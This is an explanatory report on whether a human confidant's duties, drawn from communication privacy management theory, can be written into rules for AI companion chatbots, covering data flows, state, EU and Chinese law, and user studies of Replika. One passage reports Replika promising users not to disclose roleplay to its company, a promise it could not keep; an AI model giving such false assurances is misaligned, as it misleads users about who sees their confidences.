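# Can a Confidant's Duties Be Written into Rules for AI Companions?

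## What an AI companion is, where a message to it goes, and which laws apply

An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting character, built for an ongoing personal relationship rather than a task. It has a name and a manner of talking, asks how the user's day went, and returns to things the user mentioned a month ago. People tell it what they would tell a close friend. A person who hears such a secret, the confidant, takes on duties. Communication scholar Sandra Petronio describes them in communication privacy management theory, her account of how people decide who may know their private information and on what terms. The confidant should not pass the secret on or exploit it, should keep to the agreed terms and revise them with the person who shared it, and should repair any breach.

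A secret told to an AI companion also reaches the provider, the company that offers the companion and holds its data. The provider usually keeps a written record of the conversation. Its use of that record is governed largely by data-protection and consumer law, much of which predates AI companions. Users may have only the legal rights of a customer, even if they expect the companion to be as discreet as a friend.

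### Companions, assistants and therapy apps

Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, is one of the oldest well-known companions. Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have written. Large platforms now offer companions too. *State Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm Knobbe Martens, gives Meta AI as an example of a platform whose companion chatbots act as assistants, friends or even romantic partners.

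OpenAI and Google build general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini mainly for tasks like drafting a letter, fixing code or looking something up. Therapy apps also have a task, but it is medical or near-medical. Wysa, for example, leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. American legislators often write separate laws for such apps. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports at least eight state laws that deal only with mental-health bots, in addition to the twelve on companions.

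Companions are harder to distinguish from assistants, because people confide in both. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A third of those users consider the bot a friend. ChatGPT is still an assistant by the definition above, which depends on what the provider built rather than how people use it.

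According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), most legal definitions cover a system that simulates a continuing human-like relationship, remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a discussion of the user's personal life. In several states, the definition applies only if the system also asks emotional or personal questions unprompted. Most of the laws exempt virtual assistants, customer-service bots and office tools. Five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) start from wider wording, which according to Tobey and colleagues covers any bot that simulates human conversation. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* describes the California and New York definitions as depending on whether a system asks for past details and remembers them, so the feature that brings a product under the companion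 laws also leaves a record of users' secrets.

The best figure on how many people use AI as a companion comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had done so (reported in Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The figure covers only young people, and it measures a use of AI rather than use of a particular type of product, so it presumably includes some who confided in a general assistant.

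### The case of Mara

Mara is an invented user, an adult who has talked to the same companion most evenings for several months. One night she tells it that she is drinking again and that her sister is secretly pregnant. She asks it never to bring up the drinking again. Weeks later she writes that she does not want to live.

Mara's drinking is her own secret, and it is also health information, which many privacy laws treat as especially sensitive. The pregnancy is her sister's secret. The sister has never opened the app or agreed to anything, and she has no reason to suspect that a company has a record of her pregnancy. Mara's request about the drinking concerns what the companion may say to her, not what the provider may tell anyone else. A good friend might decide not to keep quiet about Mara's last message.

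This report does not specify where Mara lives. A provider in California can serve one user in Dublin and another in Sacramento from the same server, but different laws protect them.

### Where her message goes

Providers build their systems differently and seldom publish the details, but the usual route of a message looks much the same across products.

Mara's phone encrypts the sentence about her drinking and sends it to the provider's servers. The encryption protects the sentence from eavesdroppers on the way. It does not normally keep it from the provider, whose software has to work on readable text. (When two people write to each other on Signal, only their own devices hold the keys. A companion that runs on a company's servers has no device at the other end except the company's.)

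On the server, a program assembles a long text for the language model, which will write the reply. The text begins with the character's instructions, which the provider or the character's creator wrote. These set the companion's name and temperament, whether it is Mara's friend or her partner, and which subjects are off limits. The program then adds notes from earlier conversations, the latest stretch of the chat, and the new sentence, in that order. It has to do this every time because the model retains nothing from one reply to the next. The companion seems to know Mara because the program has put facts about her back into the text.

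The model then computes a reply, a word or part of a word at a time. Some providers run their own model. Others rent one from a larger AI company, which then receives Mara's sentence and the notes about her life, and may keep a copy for a while to check for abuse. Many services also run messages through classifiers, smaller programs that sort text into categories such as sexual content or self-harm. In the United States, all twelve state laws on companions require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, as Tobey and colleagues note. A provider probably cannot comply without a program that scans every message, so in those states Mara's companion cannot be a confidant whose provider never looks at her messages.

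Both the sentence and the reply go into the chat log, a database that stores each message under Mara's account with a timestamp. The log lets her scroll back or continue the conversation on a new phone. Copies also go into backups, which a provider typically overwrites on its own schedule.

The memory store is separate from the message log. During or after a conversation, another program picks out facts that look worth keeping and saves them as short notes, such as "Mara is drinking again" and "Mara's sister is pregnant." It often saves each note with a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning, so that the software can search by subject. If Mara mentions a month later that she is going to her sister's for the weekend, the software may find the note about the pregnancy and add it to the text given to the model. Deleting a message from the log does not necessarily delete the note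 in the memory store. Mara's request never to raise the drinking is also just text, so it has an effect only if the provider's software saves it and gives it to the model whenever the subject might come up. Even then, the model may fail to follow it.

Staff or contractors may also read chats that a classifier has flagged, or rate samples of replies for quality. Engineers may use logs to train the next model. Training spreads a text's influence across billions of numerical settings, so nobody can simply delete it afterwards. Advertisers seldom need the chat itself, because a provider can sort users by what they talk about and sell access to the group. An advertising network's tracking code in the app can also report that Mara opened it at two in the morning. Whether any of this happens to her sentence depends on the provider's policy, her settings and the law.

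### The laws that apply

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and the companies that process data for them. It applies even to an American provider with no office in Europe if that provider offers its companion to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. National data-protection authorities enforce it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher.

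Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 has prohibited unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce since Congress amended it in 1938. It binds nearly every business, with exceptions for banks and some others. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and a user like Mara cannot sue under it. A first violation usually brings an order and no fine. Breaking that order can bring a fine of up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum the FTC set in January 2025, and every further day can count as a new violation. States have their own consumer-protection statutes, and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states used theirs to sue OpenAI in October 2026.

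The twelve state laws on companion chatbots bind the companies that offer such bots to people in the state. New York's took effect first, on 5 November 2025, California's followed in January 2026, and Hawaii's is also in force. The other nine start in 2027 according to Tobey and colleagues, although Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, the main difference between those two states' laws is that only the attorney general can enforce New York's, while users can sue under California's. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists such private rights of action among the main regulatory trends. The laws set no common maximum penalty. New York's allows up to $15,000 a day, and California's gives a successful plaintiff actual damages or $1,000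 per violation, whichever is greater. Tobey and colleagues find four principles across the twelve laws (telling users that the bot is an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and not posing as a licensed professional), but confidentiality is not among them.

Twelve states still seem to have companion laws in December 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists fifteen states, but it counts any enacted chatbot law. The extra three are Maine, New Hampshire and Utah; Utah's law, for example, is about mental-health bots. California passed a further law in September 2026, on risk assessments and independent audits to protect children, but it was already among the twelve. Pennsylvania and Michigan could join them. Pennsylvania's House passed a companion bill by 133 votes to 70 on 28 September and sent it to the Senate (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids’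 chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026), and a Michigan bill has cleared one chamber (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Jason Ortitay, the senior Republican on the committee that handled the Pennsylvania bill, objected that it would have companies "collect more information on everyone". A provider that must treat children differently first has to find out who is a child, so a law meant to protect users can lead companies to hold more data about them.

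New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, applies to chatbot developers when a companion interacts with someone under 18. It bans twelve categories of "unsafe" feature and takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Levy mentions shutting down the chatbot and destroying data as other possible remedies. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told both reporters that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. The law doesn't protect Mara, because she is an adult.

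China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes them as one of the first comprehensive national policies on companions. They bind providers of services that simulate a person's character and way of thinking to give the Chinese public continuing emotional company. They don't cover work assistants or customer-service bots. App stores must also check a companion's safety filings before listing it. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), considers the Measures unlikely to apply to providers abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the Measures with other authorities, including the Ministry of Public Security. The highest fine is RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life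 and health and cause actual harm.

For a large provider that is a trivial sum, and the authorities' power to order it to stop offering the service is a much more serious threat. The low cap also applies only where no other statute sets a penalty. China's Personal Information Protection Law sets a maximum penalty of RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover for mishandling personal data, so a Chinese provider that misused what Mara said about her drinking could be fined up to that much.

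## What a confidant owes in communication privacy management theory

If Mara had told all this to a human friend, no regulator would take an interest in the conversation, but she would still feel that her friend owed it to her to at least keep it quiet, and probably owed her more than that. Communication privacy management theory (CPM) describes what people in her position expect, which is a separate question from what the friend really owes her.

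Sandra Petronio has published on privacy since 1986. Her 1991 article on how married couples manage private information contained an early model of communication privacy management (CPM), and her 2002 book *Boundaries of Privacy* set out the full theory. Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, credit the psychologist Irwin Altman with the groundwork and count more than a thousand citations of CPM since. Earlier research on self-disclosure had concentrated on the speaker and on how telling someone more brings two people closer, and Petronio added the listener. Petronio, Child and Hall, in *Communication Privacy Management Theory*, explain that she also cared less about the content of a disclosure than about how vulnerable it makes the speaker feel. Mara, for example, might keep her drinking secret, while somebody else might tell stories about theirs at parties.

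### Six principles

Petronio and Reierson, in *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality* (2009), apply the theory to confidences and reduce it to six principles:

1. People believe that they own their private information.
2. Because they believe they own it, they also believe they have the right to control it.
3. They control it through privacy rules, which they develop from criteria that matter to them.
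4. Once they tell someone, the information changes its nature, and the confidant becomes a co-owner.
5. Ideally, the co-owners then negotiate shared rules about telling third parties.
6. People do not negotiate consistently, effectively or actively, so boundary turbulence can follow: a disruption in how the co-owners control what reaches outsiders.

The "boundary" is a metaphorical line around everyone who knows the information, and the thicker it is, the less gets through. The criteria for privacy rules include culture, gender, motive and a weighing of risks against benefits. The rules change when circumstances do. A divorced couple, for example, cannot keep confiding in each other on the terms they had as spouses.

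Someone who buys half a house can usually sell that half, but a confidant who becomes a co-owner of information mostly acquires responsibilities, while the original owner still feels that the information is theirs to control. Petronio writes that people *believe* they own their information and that they *ideally* negotiate. These principles describe what people take for granted and what tends to prevent trouble, neither of which establishes what anyone must do.

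### What the owner and the confidant negotiate

Linkage rules determine who else may know. People choose further confidants by their closeness, discretion and position, among other things. Rose (2025), in the ethics chapter of *Communication in Practice*, invents a case in which such a rule fails. Sydney wins $18,000 at a casino and asks Terri not to tell anyone. Terri tells her boyfriend Josh, on condition that he doesn't repeat it. Josh decides that one more friend will be safe and tells Pete, who posts it online. Terri and Josh each thought they were keeping the secret within a small circle, but neither had asked Sydney how big the circle could be. Clear rules do seem to help. Petronio and Reierson cite a study by Golish in which stepfamilies with clear rules about what information could pass between custodial and noncustodial relatives had less conflict.

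Permeability rules set how much private information crosses a boundary, in depth, breadth and amount. Greene and Serovich, whose work Petronio and Reierson also cite, found that people with HIV wanted immediate family to have the most access to their test results and people outside the family, such as employers, to have the least. These rules also apply inside the boundary. People who share a secret may still not be free to discuss it with one another, and if it is volatile enough they may make it taboo, as when two people both know about an affair and never mention it. Mara's request that her friend never bring up the drinking again is a rule of this kind.

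Ownership rules settle who may decide alone to share private information. If a man tells his sister that he has lost his job, she may assume that she can tell their mother, because their family shares such news. He may think that he told only her. In another example from Petronio and Reierson, a young woman tells her older sister that she is pregnant, and the older sister feels she has to tell their parents. Even if the older sister is acting in the younger one's interest, the younger one may feel betrayed. Petronio and Child call such rules "control rules" and describe how widely they vary. Some owners tell a confidant to pass the news to anyone they trust, and others begin with "don't tell anybody but".

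Mara's friend needs to know whether she may tell her own husband and, if so, whether she may mention the drinking or only say that Mara is having a hard time. She also needs to know whether she may ring Mara's doctor without asking Mara first. Petronio and colleagues report a study by Hall, which found that people who told friends about their mental health do not always set explicit rules and often rely on norms already implicit in the friendship. Stating a rule does not guarantee that a friend will follow it. According to Petronio and Child, the research is inconsistent on whether recipients follow the owner's rules, even when the owner expects them to.

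### Friends, banks and bartenders

Confidants differ in why the owner of the information told them. A shareholder is told because the owner judged them worthy of knowing, and the owner counts on them to keep the information as the owner would. The best friend whom Petronio and Reierson use to introduce co-ownership fits this description. A stakeholder, such as a doctor, is told because the owner needs something from them. Petronio and Reierson give the example of a bank, whose customers share their financial details to get banking done and expect it not to pass those details to outsiders. The bank's stake in its customers' information covers only their finances.

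Confidants also differ in how they came to know. A deliberate confidant seeks the information out, as therapists, priests and doctors do, sometimes from people who resist telling them. A reluctant confidant receives it without asking. Bartenders, care-home staff and airline passengers hear confessions they would rather not have heard, and may feel responsible for a stranger's secret and unsure what to do about it. Petronio and colleagues later add the inferential confidant, who expects to hear things because of the relationship, as a sibling or an old friend might.

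The two distinctions are independent. A doctor is a deliberate stakeholder, while a best friend may be a shareholder who never asked to be told. The bartender doesn't fit well as either a stakeholder or a shareholder, because he doesn't need the secret to do his job and nobody judged him worthy of it.

A relationship with a confidant can be uncomfortable even if nobody leaks anything. People often answer a secret with one of their own, to put the other person at ease or to show that they understand. In a study of nursing homes by Petronio and Kovach, the nurses knew all about the residents' private matters and told them little or nothing in return. The residents found this disturbing, and often tried to make the exchange more equal by asking the nurses probing personal questions.

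### Three kinds of breach

The first kind of breach in Petronio and Reierson is the discrepancy breach, in which the owner expected information to be handled one way and it was handled another. Gloria, a receptionist, had a biopsy for breast cancer and assumed that her doctor would call her at home or ask her to come in. Instead, a nurse called her at work, while she was registering people for a workshop, and told her that she had stage-four cancer and should get her affairs in order. Gloria said that she understood, but she was in shock and afterwards remembered only the remark about her affairs.

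The nurse was entitled to know the result, and Gloria was supposed to hear it. The breach lay in who told her, where, and how, whether or not a stranger overheard. A confidant can therefore fail the owner of a secret without revealing it to anyone new, and a rule against disclosure to third parties would not cover that failure.

In a privacy ownership violation, the owner loses the chance to exercise control that they assumed they had. Petronio and Reierson give two examples from interviews with patients. One patient was in a special unit whose staff met weekly to discuss test results, and she learned what the doctor had said only from a nurse. Another moved to a new general practitioner, who looked up her earlier tests on the computer without asking her. She was surprised that he could, and wondered who else could read them. The doctor would probably have been baffled by her complaint, because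 he would have thought he was only doing his job.

In the third category, preemptive privacy control, the owner expects a breach and holds back. Listing this as a breach is strange, because the confidant has not done anything yet. One woman did not tell her new doctor that she had once had gonorrhoea, long since cured, because she feared he would think badly of her. Abused children in one of Petronio's own studies revealed a little and watched the reaction. They said more if the adult responded well and stopped if the adult laughed at or ignored them. Some celebrities in Los Angeles make their nannies sign nondisclosure agreements. It seems more accurate to call all this a consequence of earlier breaches or the expectation of new ones, and it can be serious when the person who stays silent needs help.

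How much a breach hurts depends partly on how many people receive the information. Petronio and Child describe a study by Aloia of 216 college students, who felt more anger, fear and sadness when more people had received it.

### Deriving the five duties

Petronio and Reierson do not list a confidant's duties, but their chapter and the later one support five, some more strongly than others.

| Duty | Basis in CPM | Stated or inferred |
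|---|---|---|
| Not to pass information on | Owners expect confidants to abide by what the two decided about third parties | Stated |
| Not to use it for one's own ends | Confidants have a responsibility to serve the owner's needs; a bank's stake stops at money | Inferred |
| To reveal and raise only what was agreed | Permeability rules and taboo topics | Stated for revealing; for raising, clearest in the later chapter |
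| To settle and revise the terms with the owner | Co-owners negotiate rules and adjust them after trouble | Stated, as an ideal |
| To repair a breach | Turbulence makes repair work necessary | Repair stated; that the confidant owes it, inferred |

The duty about raising a subject depends on a small change in how permeability rules are defined. In 2009 these rules mainly concerned how much outsiders learn, with taboo topics as a special case. Petronio and colleagues define them as rules about how much and how often people discuss the information, both within and outside the group that knows it. Under that definition, Mara's request about the drinking is an ordinary permeability rule, and her friend breaks it by asking over lunch whether she is still off the wine.

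The theory gives less support for a duty of repair. Petronio and Reierson write that a breach leaves the relationship in need of repair, but they don't say who should repair it. In practice, the owner often does. Petronio and colleagues call the process recalibration and imagine how it might go between two partners, Jamie and Quinn, after Quinn has told friends about their sex life. If Quinn apologises and explains that the rule had slipped Quinn's mind, the two can review their rules and carry on. If Quinn broke the rule on purpose, Jamie may simply stop confiding, which protects Jamie but doesn't repair the relationship. In the same chapter, they concede that researchers still need to learn how people mend such breakdowns, or why they choose not to. To derive a duty from this, one has to add the ordinary moral idea that whoever caused the damage should help to put it right.

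The duty not to exploit a secret has the least support in CPM, because nearly all of the theory concerns third parties. If Mara's friend tells no one about the drinking but waits for an evening when Mara is low and ashamed to ask her for a loan, no outsider has learned anything and no linkage rule has failed. The six principles don't cover what the friend did, though most people would think it worse than carelessly mentioning the drinking to a husband.

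Petronio and Reierson offer hints about whether confidants may use a secret for their own ends. They write that both shareholders and stakeholders have a "fiduciary responsibility" to fulfil the original owner's needs, and a confidant who turns the secret against its owner hardly meets that responsibility. But they also accept that confidants may benefit, for instance by becoming a more trusted friend. People often use what they hear. If the friend drinks less herself after listening to Mara, she has put the secret to her own use, and Mara would probably be glad.

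Writers on professional ethics come closer to defining this duty. According to *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter, a client hands over information only to get proper advice. The chapter uses this premise to show that the professional may not share the information, but it also counts against using the information for an unrelated purpose. The philosopher Rem Edwards addresses use more directly. In *Confidentiality and the Professions*, Edwards includes in a person's control over private information the power to decide how others use it, as well as who has access. With that addition, the duty becomes reasonably definite. A confidant may learn from a secret, but may not use it against the owner or for a purpose other than the one the owner confided it for.

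### From expectation to obligation

In law, a fiduciary duty is a duty, enforceable in court, to act loyally for someone who trusts and depends on you. Petronio and Reierson use "fiduciary" in a weaker sense, to mean that the original owner *sees* the confidant as having such responsibilities. Petronio and colleagues later recast the theory as eight axioms, in which they again attribute the responsibility to the owner's perception. If Mara sees her friend this way, that does not give the friend a fiduciary duty in law.

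Even a duty that a whole profession publicly accepts may have no legal force. Edwards gives the example of American vets, who pledge to keep their clients' confidences. A vet who refuses on those grounds to give an animal's records to its new owner will lose if the new owner goes to court.

But the step from expectation to moral obligation comes first, and it is a significant step. Rose says CPM describes very well how secret-keeping goes wrong but gives no clear guidelines for what to do. An argument that goes straight from "Mara expects her friend to keep quiet" to "her friend must keep quiet" has at least three problems.

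Owners and confidants can have conflicting expectations. The CPM Center, a research centre devoted to the theory, writes that owners expect to keep total control of what they tell, even though the person they tell becomes a co-owner. In another version of the Jamie and Quinn story, Jamie tells Quinn about a sexually transmitted infection that could only have come from Quinn. Two days later Jamie wakes to about a dozen mocking tweets. Quinn argues that the information concerns Quinn's health too, and that Quinn can do what they want with it. Both partners believe they own the information, so if belief were enough to create an obligation, Quinn would have both a duty to keep quiet and a right to talk.

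Expectations can also be one-sided. A passenger who spends a flight describing his affair may expect his neighbour to keep it to herself, but if that expectation bound her, anybody could put a stranger under a duty just by talking. Expectations can be mistaken too. The patient who was surprised that her new doctor could read her old results sincerely expected that he couldn't, but it is doubtful that he wronged her by looking at them before he treated her.

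So CPM needs another premise to explain why a confidant should do what the owner expects. Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* summarises several that the philosopher Sissela Bok offers. People need control over personal information to maintain their privacy and guard against danger. It is legitimate to share secrets as well as to have them, because relationships are valuable. A pledge of silence binds whoever makes it, since people give up part of their freedom of action when they promise. Professional secrecy has extra weight because it is useful to clients and to society.

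The arguments from control and from relationships explain why confidences are worth protecting, but not who has to protect them. A promise identifies who is obligated, since it binds the friend who said "I won't tell anyone" but not the airline passenger. But people can owe confidentiality without having promised it. *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1998), an article in *Nursing Ethics*, notes that an obligation of confidentiality is commonly thought to require both that someone entrusts information and that there is an express understanding not to divulge it. The article objects that much of health care does not work this way. The same is true of friendship. Mara expressly asked only that nobody raise the drinking with her. She never asked anyone to keep her sister's pregnancy private, because she would have thought it too obvious to say.

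The distinction between deliberate and reluctant confidants helps to fill the gap, although Petronio does not use it for this purpose. Someone who invites a secret, knows that the other person is counting on discretion, and lets them go on talking has encouraged that expectation, and it seems fair to hold them to it even if they promised nothing. The bartender who was only wiping the counter did not encourage it, so he owes less, though he may still have reason to be kind. This premise requires neither a contract nor a profession, and it applies most strongly to anyone who regularly invites secrets, as the makers of a companion arguably do. In *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?* (1990), Bok condemns similar behaviour, counting it as deceit when lawyers exaggerate how far confidentiality reaches in order to make clients readier to confide.

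Another popular argument for confidentiality is that people in the greatest need will hold back crucial facts, or stay away altogether, unless they can count on secrecy. The woman who hid her old gonorrhoea from her doctor is an example. Edwards points out that nearly every textbook takes this claim for granted, but when he wrote, he knew of only one empirical study that strongly supported it, in psychiatry, and none in physical medicine. He writes that 75 or more staff may have access to a patient's records in a typical hospital, and he doubts that this keeps many seriously ill people away. Bok likewise found no persuasive evidence that clients would tell lawyers less if the rules protected them less. The argument may well be right about some secrets, particularly shameful ones, but it is a prediction about behaviour and needs to be tested.

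Edwards also bases the duty on what the professional undertook, whereas Petronio's CPM starts with what the owner of the information believes. He defines confidentiality as a pledge that a profession can make public and that others can enforce, and treats the client's expectations as a complement to it. Turning the five duties into obligations also requires something on the confidant's side, whether a promise, an invitation or a professional role.

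### When the rule itself is the problem

Petronio and Reierson give the strongest reason not to treat every privacy rule as binding. People who sexually abuse children typically rely on making the subject taboo within the family. The rest of the family complies, and the silence may last for years or a lifetime. It protects the abuser from disgrace and prosecution and isolates the child.

A privacy rule can work smoothly and still have no moral force. A family that keeps the abuse of a child secret is managing its privacy successfully if we judge it only by how well the co-owners follow the rule, since everyone knows and obeys it and no outsider finds out. Yet the child owes the abuser no silence and does nothing wrong by telling a grandmother. In this case, boundary turbulence is a good thing.

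The example also shows a weakness in the idea of negotiated terms, because a child does not negotiate with an abusive parent. Nannies also have little room to negotiate when an employer requires a nondisclosure agreement, although Petronio and Reierson present those agreements as a way to clarify everyone's responsibilities. Petronio and colleagues admit that comparatively little CPM research examines power differences within relationships. An agreement that one side could not refuse, or did not understand, is poor evidence that the terms were fair.

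Bok makes the limit part of the duty itself. Lee's *Bok on Confidentiality* quotes her principle of confidentiality as a duty to protect confidences against third parties "under certain circumstances". Bok explains the circumstances through four constraints that she thinks societies need. Every society has to restrain violence, deceit and betrayal, by which she means going back on one's word. Many also restrain excessive secrecy. The constraint on betrayal gives a promise of silence its force. But silence that shields violence, deceit or broken promises undermines the constraints that made it worth respecting, and the harm grows when the person it protects has power over others.

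She thinks all deceit needs a strong justification, whereas secrecy often needs none. Her hard cases come from law, where a professional duty of silence can put somebody else at risk. In one, a client tells his lawyer that he cannot stop sexually abusing his small children, but he still wants to sue for custody of them. She remarks that the lawyer's reluctance to keep the secret is no comfort to the children. She thinks a profession's exceptions to ordinary morality should be few, publicly justified and open to withdrawal if people exploit them.

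The theory has limits even when no one means harm. Petronio and colleagues describe someone who tells friends that conflict with a partner sometimes leaves them suicidal, and asks them to keep it to themselves. One friend may tell others anyway, because safety seems more important than the request. This fully describes what friends do, but it doesn't establish whether the friend was right. The owner's expectation can't be used to decide that, since the owner expected silence. Mara may expect silence just as firmly when she writes that she does not want to live.

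## Who the confidant is: the character or the company

When Mara tells a friend a secret, the same person hears it, remembers it, decides whom to tell and has to face her afterwards. When she tells a companion, a character answers her, but a company she may hardly think about keeps the record and decides what happens to it. Applying the five duties to a companion first requires working out whether the character or the company owes them.

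### Horizontal and vertical privacy

In 2019, the communication researcher Philipp Masur distinguished two kinds of online privacy. Horizontal privacy is privacy from other people, such as friends and colleagues who might see a post and think less of its author. Vertical privacy is privacy from institutions, mainly companies and governments, which collect and use personal data. Chiu and Foote (2026), of Purdue University, apply the distinction to AI companions. They note that people have generally worried more about horizontal privacy, although growing awareness of data collection has drawn attention to vertical privacy too.

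On an ordinary messaging app, the confidant and the company are easy to tell apart. If Mara texts her sister, she may worry that her sister will tell their mother and, separately, that the app's owner analyses her messages. She can trust her sister but distrust the app, and if she distrusts it enough, she can switch to another one and keep confiding in her sister.

The company that runs a companion also supplies the character the user talks to. Mara cannot tell the character about her drinking without also telling the company, and she experiences the company's decisions as the behaviour of a friend. Suppose an engineer changes how the software selects old notes, and the next evening the companion asks about her drinking. Mara will probably feel that a friend has let her down. Chiu and Foote similarly observe that harm caused by a company's data practices can feel interpersonal.

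### Fifteen users

Studies have found that people will open up to a chatbot. In 2018 Ho, Hancock and Miner reported that students who talked about their feelings benefited about equally whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. In 2020 Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues ran a chatbot for three weeks and found that people disclosed more deeply when it was programmed to share more about "itself". These experiments measured what people disclosed and how they felt about it, but provide little evidence about whom the participants thought they were telling.

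Chiu and Foote came closer to that question in 15 Zoom interviews between 17 February and 1 March 2025. They recruited through CloudResearch Connect, an online pool of research participants, and a Reddit forum for Replika users, and used a survey to screen for adults who had used a companion in the previous three months. They mainly wanted people who had confided in one, but included a few who said they never shared anything private. The eight men and seven women were between 18 and 44, and ten mainly used Replika. Each received a $15 gift card. The interviewers asked participants what they were comfortable sharing, who they thought could see it, whether it belonged to them or to the company, and how far they could delete or restrict it.

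Participants in Chiu and Foote's study came to AI companions for support without judgement. One said of her Replika that "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Participants still held things back, and one described the secrets they shared as in a "medium range", well short of their deepest ones.

Participants confided more deeply as the companion seemed to remember them, and several ended up sharing more than they had meant to. Some contrasted this with general assistants. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed like a very intelligent box to put information into, whereas the companion almost seemed to have an identity.

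Participants also felt safe because a companion doesn't know their friends or family. One said that with Replika there is "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". She is mostly right if "somebody" means her mother or her colleagues. But she was comparing Replika with human friends, and Replika, unlike a friend, is run by a company that keeps a transcript. Another participant followed a rule of ordinary manners and said nothing about other people that would be upsetting to say to their faces. That rule would not have protected Mara's sister, since Mara said nothing unkind about her.

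Attitudes to the companies ranged from suspicion to trust. One participant had read the privacy rules before starting. Another was confident that the provider would use the data carefully, and a third didn't much care, thinking the data was probably unimportant. Many wanted better companions and knew that training on their conversations might help to produce them, but worried about leaks and misuse.

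The last numbered theme covers ownership and control. One participant thought the information was shared between the user, Replika and the company. Another insisted it belonged to the user alone and that the company should not have access without consent. A third was content for the companion to keep their conversations as her own experiences, "to share with whatever tech family she feels comfortable with". Participants protected themselves by giving false names, setting up separate email accounts or withholding photographs. They felt in control of what they typed, but much less so of what happened to it afterwards. One assumed the provider would keep a copy of a chat even if the user deleted it.

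Chiu and Foote call the relationship with the character "simulated co-ownership". The user applies the rules of friendship to something that feels like a partner, but the character cannot hold information in trust or help set the terms, so the user manages the boundary alone. They find "vertical resignation" towards the company, in which people still feel that the information is theirs but accept that the company now controls it and that they probably can't get it back.

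Chiu and Foote's claim that the AI cannot adapt to changing privacy rules seems overstated. Some of their own participants removed conversations from a companion's memory to shape what it "knew" about them. A provider could also build software that saves Mara's request about the drinking and follows it. But the software would lose nothing by breaking her trust, and it could not answer to her for doing so.

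Several participants were more worried that the company would lose their data than that it would collect too much. One was fond of the companion and enjoyed the conversations, and so feared they might disappear. This worry makes sense if the companion's identity depends mostly on the stored history. An old friend who lost every letter from Mara would still know her, but a companion that loses its notes has to start again. CPM's five duties mostly require restraint, and none is a duty to remember. These users may dread deletion, which privacy advocates tend to regard as protection.

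Chiu and Foote interviewed fifteen people who volunteered to discuss their companions with a stranger. They stopped finding new themes after about ten interviews, which suggests that they had heard the main kinds of answer from people like these, but such a sample cannot show how common each answer is among users. All the participants were active users, so the sample excluded anyone who had quit after a bad experience with privacy and may make people look more trusting or more resigned than they are. The interviewers also asked directly who owned the information, and some participants may never have thought of their chats as owned until then. Interviews also cannot establish that a friendly design causes people to disclose more, since people who want to confide may choose friendlier products.

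### What users tell each other

Reddit posts have an advantage over interviews because no researcher prompted them. For *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues collected 1,993 posts from the largest Replika forum in May 2024 and analysed 111 of them, along with 4,401 comments. Users described their Replika as a confidant or a safe space. They told it about their days, mental health and sexual preferences, and some also wanted to give it access to their calendar and health data.

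The users seldom discussed privacy explicitly. When they mentioned Luka, the company behind Replika, they often described it as an intruder. Luka had restricted sexual roleplay in February 2023, and its updates could change a companion's personality overnight. One user said that during sexual roleplay, Replika sometimes promised not to disclose anything to Luka. A human lover could keep that promise, but Replika is Luka's own product, and its replies cannot stop the company from storing the conversation.

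For *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) searched 79 forums for terms such as "privacy", "tracking" and "delete account", and found 2,909 posts from the year to November 2025. Because they searched specifically for privacy concerns, the large number of posts doesn't contradict Henriksen and colleagues, and it cannot show how many users worry. The posts do show that users' worries change as a relationship goes on.

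At the start, people object to demands that seem out of proportion to a chat with a fictional partner, such as a face scan or an identity document. When a platform asked one user to link a personal email account, the user wrote that a companion "doesn't need access to everything in my email account". Once the chats become intimate, users treat them more like a diary. Another user compared stored memories to "surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends". Many then try to work out what the company is doing from privacy badges and policies that seem to conflict. When they leave, deletion may not be final. One user kept getting messages from a companion after clearing and archiving its chat.

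In another post, a user described trying to set terms with the character itself. The companion had saved notes about the user's social anxiety after a traumatic experience. The user asked it not to add more memories, then said it would be better to delete everything and start again. The user wrote that the companion didn't respond with much empathy, and permanently deleted the account. With a friend, this conversation might have settled the matter, but the user's remaining option was to end the relationship by deleting the account, which the company allowed.

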